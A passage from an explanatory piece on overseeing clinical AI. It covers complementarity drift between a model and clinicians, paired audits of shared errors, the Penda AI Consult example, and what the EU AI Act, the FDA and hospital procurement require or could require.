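An update can make a model more accurate overall but increase the errors it shares with clinicians. Suppose a new version lowers the model's error rate in the example from 7.5% to 5%, but shared errors rise from 1.5% to 2% of cases. Per 1,000 cases, the model now makes 25 fewer errors, but the model and the clinicians are both wrong in five more cases. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift. It can also happen without an update, if clinicians gradually stop forming their own view.

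Distinguishing a shared-error rate of 2% from one of 1.5% would take about 11,000 cases in each of two separate samples. A much more efficient check is to run the new version on the cases from the first audit, where the clinicians' unaided answers are already on file. This can't show how clinicians will behave with the new version, and old cases become less representative over time, so the hospital would still need some new ones.

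Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after every material version change, and they concede that this will be hardest where companies update often. Changes to a prompt can matter as much as changes to the model. At Penda, the prompt set the threshold for a red alert, and the team revised it during the first month. The tool's design also makes it easy to replace GPT-4o with another model, so Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment in time. Penda could switch models far faster than anyone could repeat a trial with 9,000 patients.

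### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the version adopted in 2024, high-risk systems include AI medical devices that need outside certification. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. It doesn't require this for medical AI, and it doesn't specify what share of errors oversight must catch.

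In the United States, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in its guidance on clinical decision support. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Developers don't have to show that clinicians actually do this review or that they catch mistakes. Software that analyzes medical images, such as Transpara, doesn't qualify for the exemption. For devices it does regulate, the FDA can ask for studies with clinicians, which could provide some evidence of whether they check recommendations and catch mistakes.

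Amoei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about FDA and World Health Organization guidance on managing clinical AI over its lifetime. The guidance calls for oversight and monitoring but includes no method for measuring whether a hospital's clinicians and a model make the same errors. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

Hospitals can ask for more than the law requires when they buy a system. Amoei and colleagues advise them to make the purchase conditional on evidence of how the model fails, the right to test it silently on their own patients, and access to the logs needed for a paired audit. They also advise hospitals to name the people who can pause the tool.
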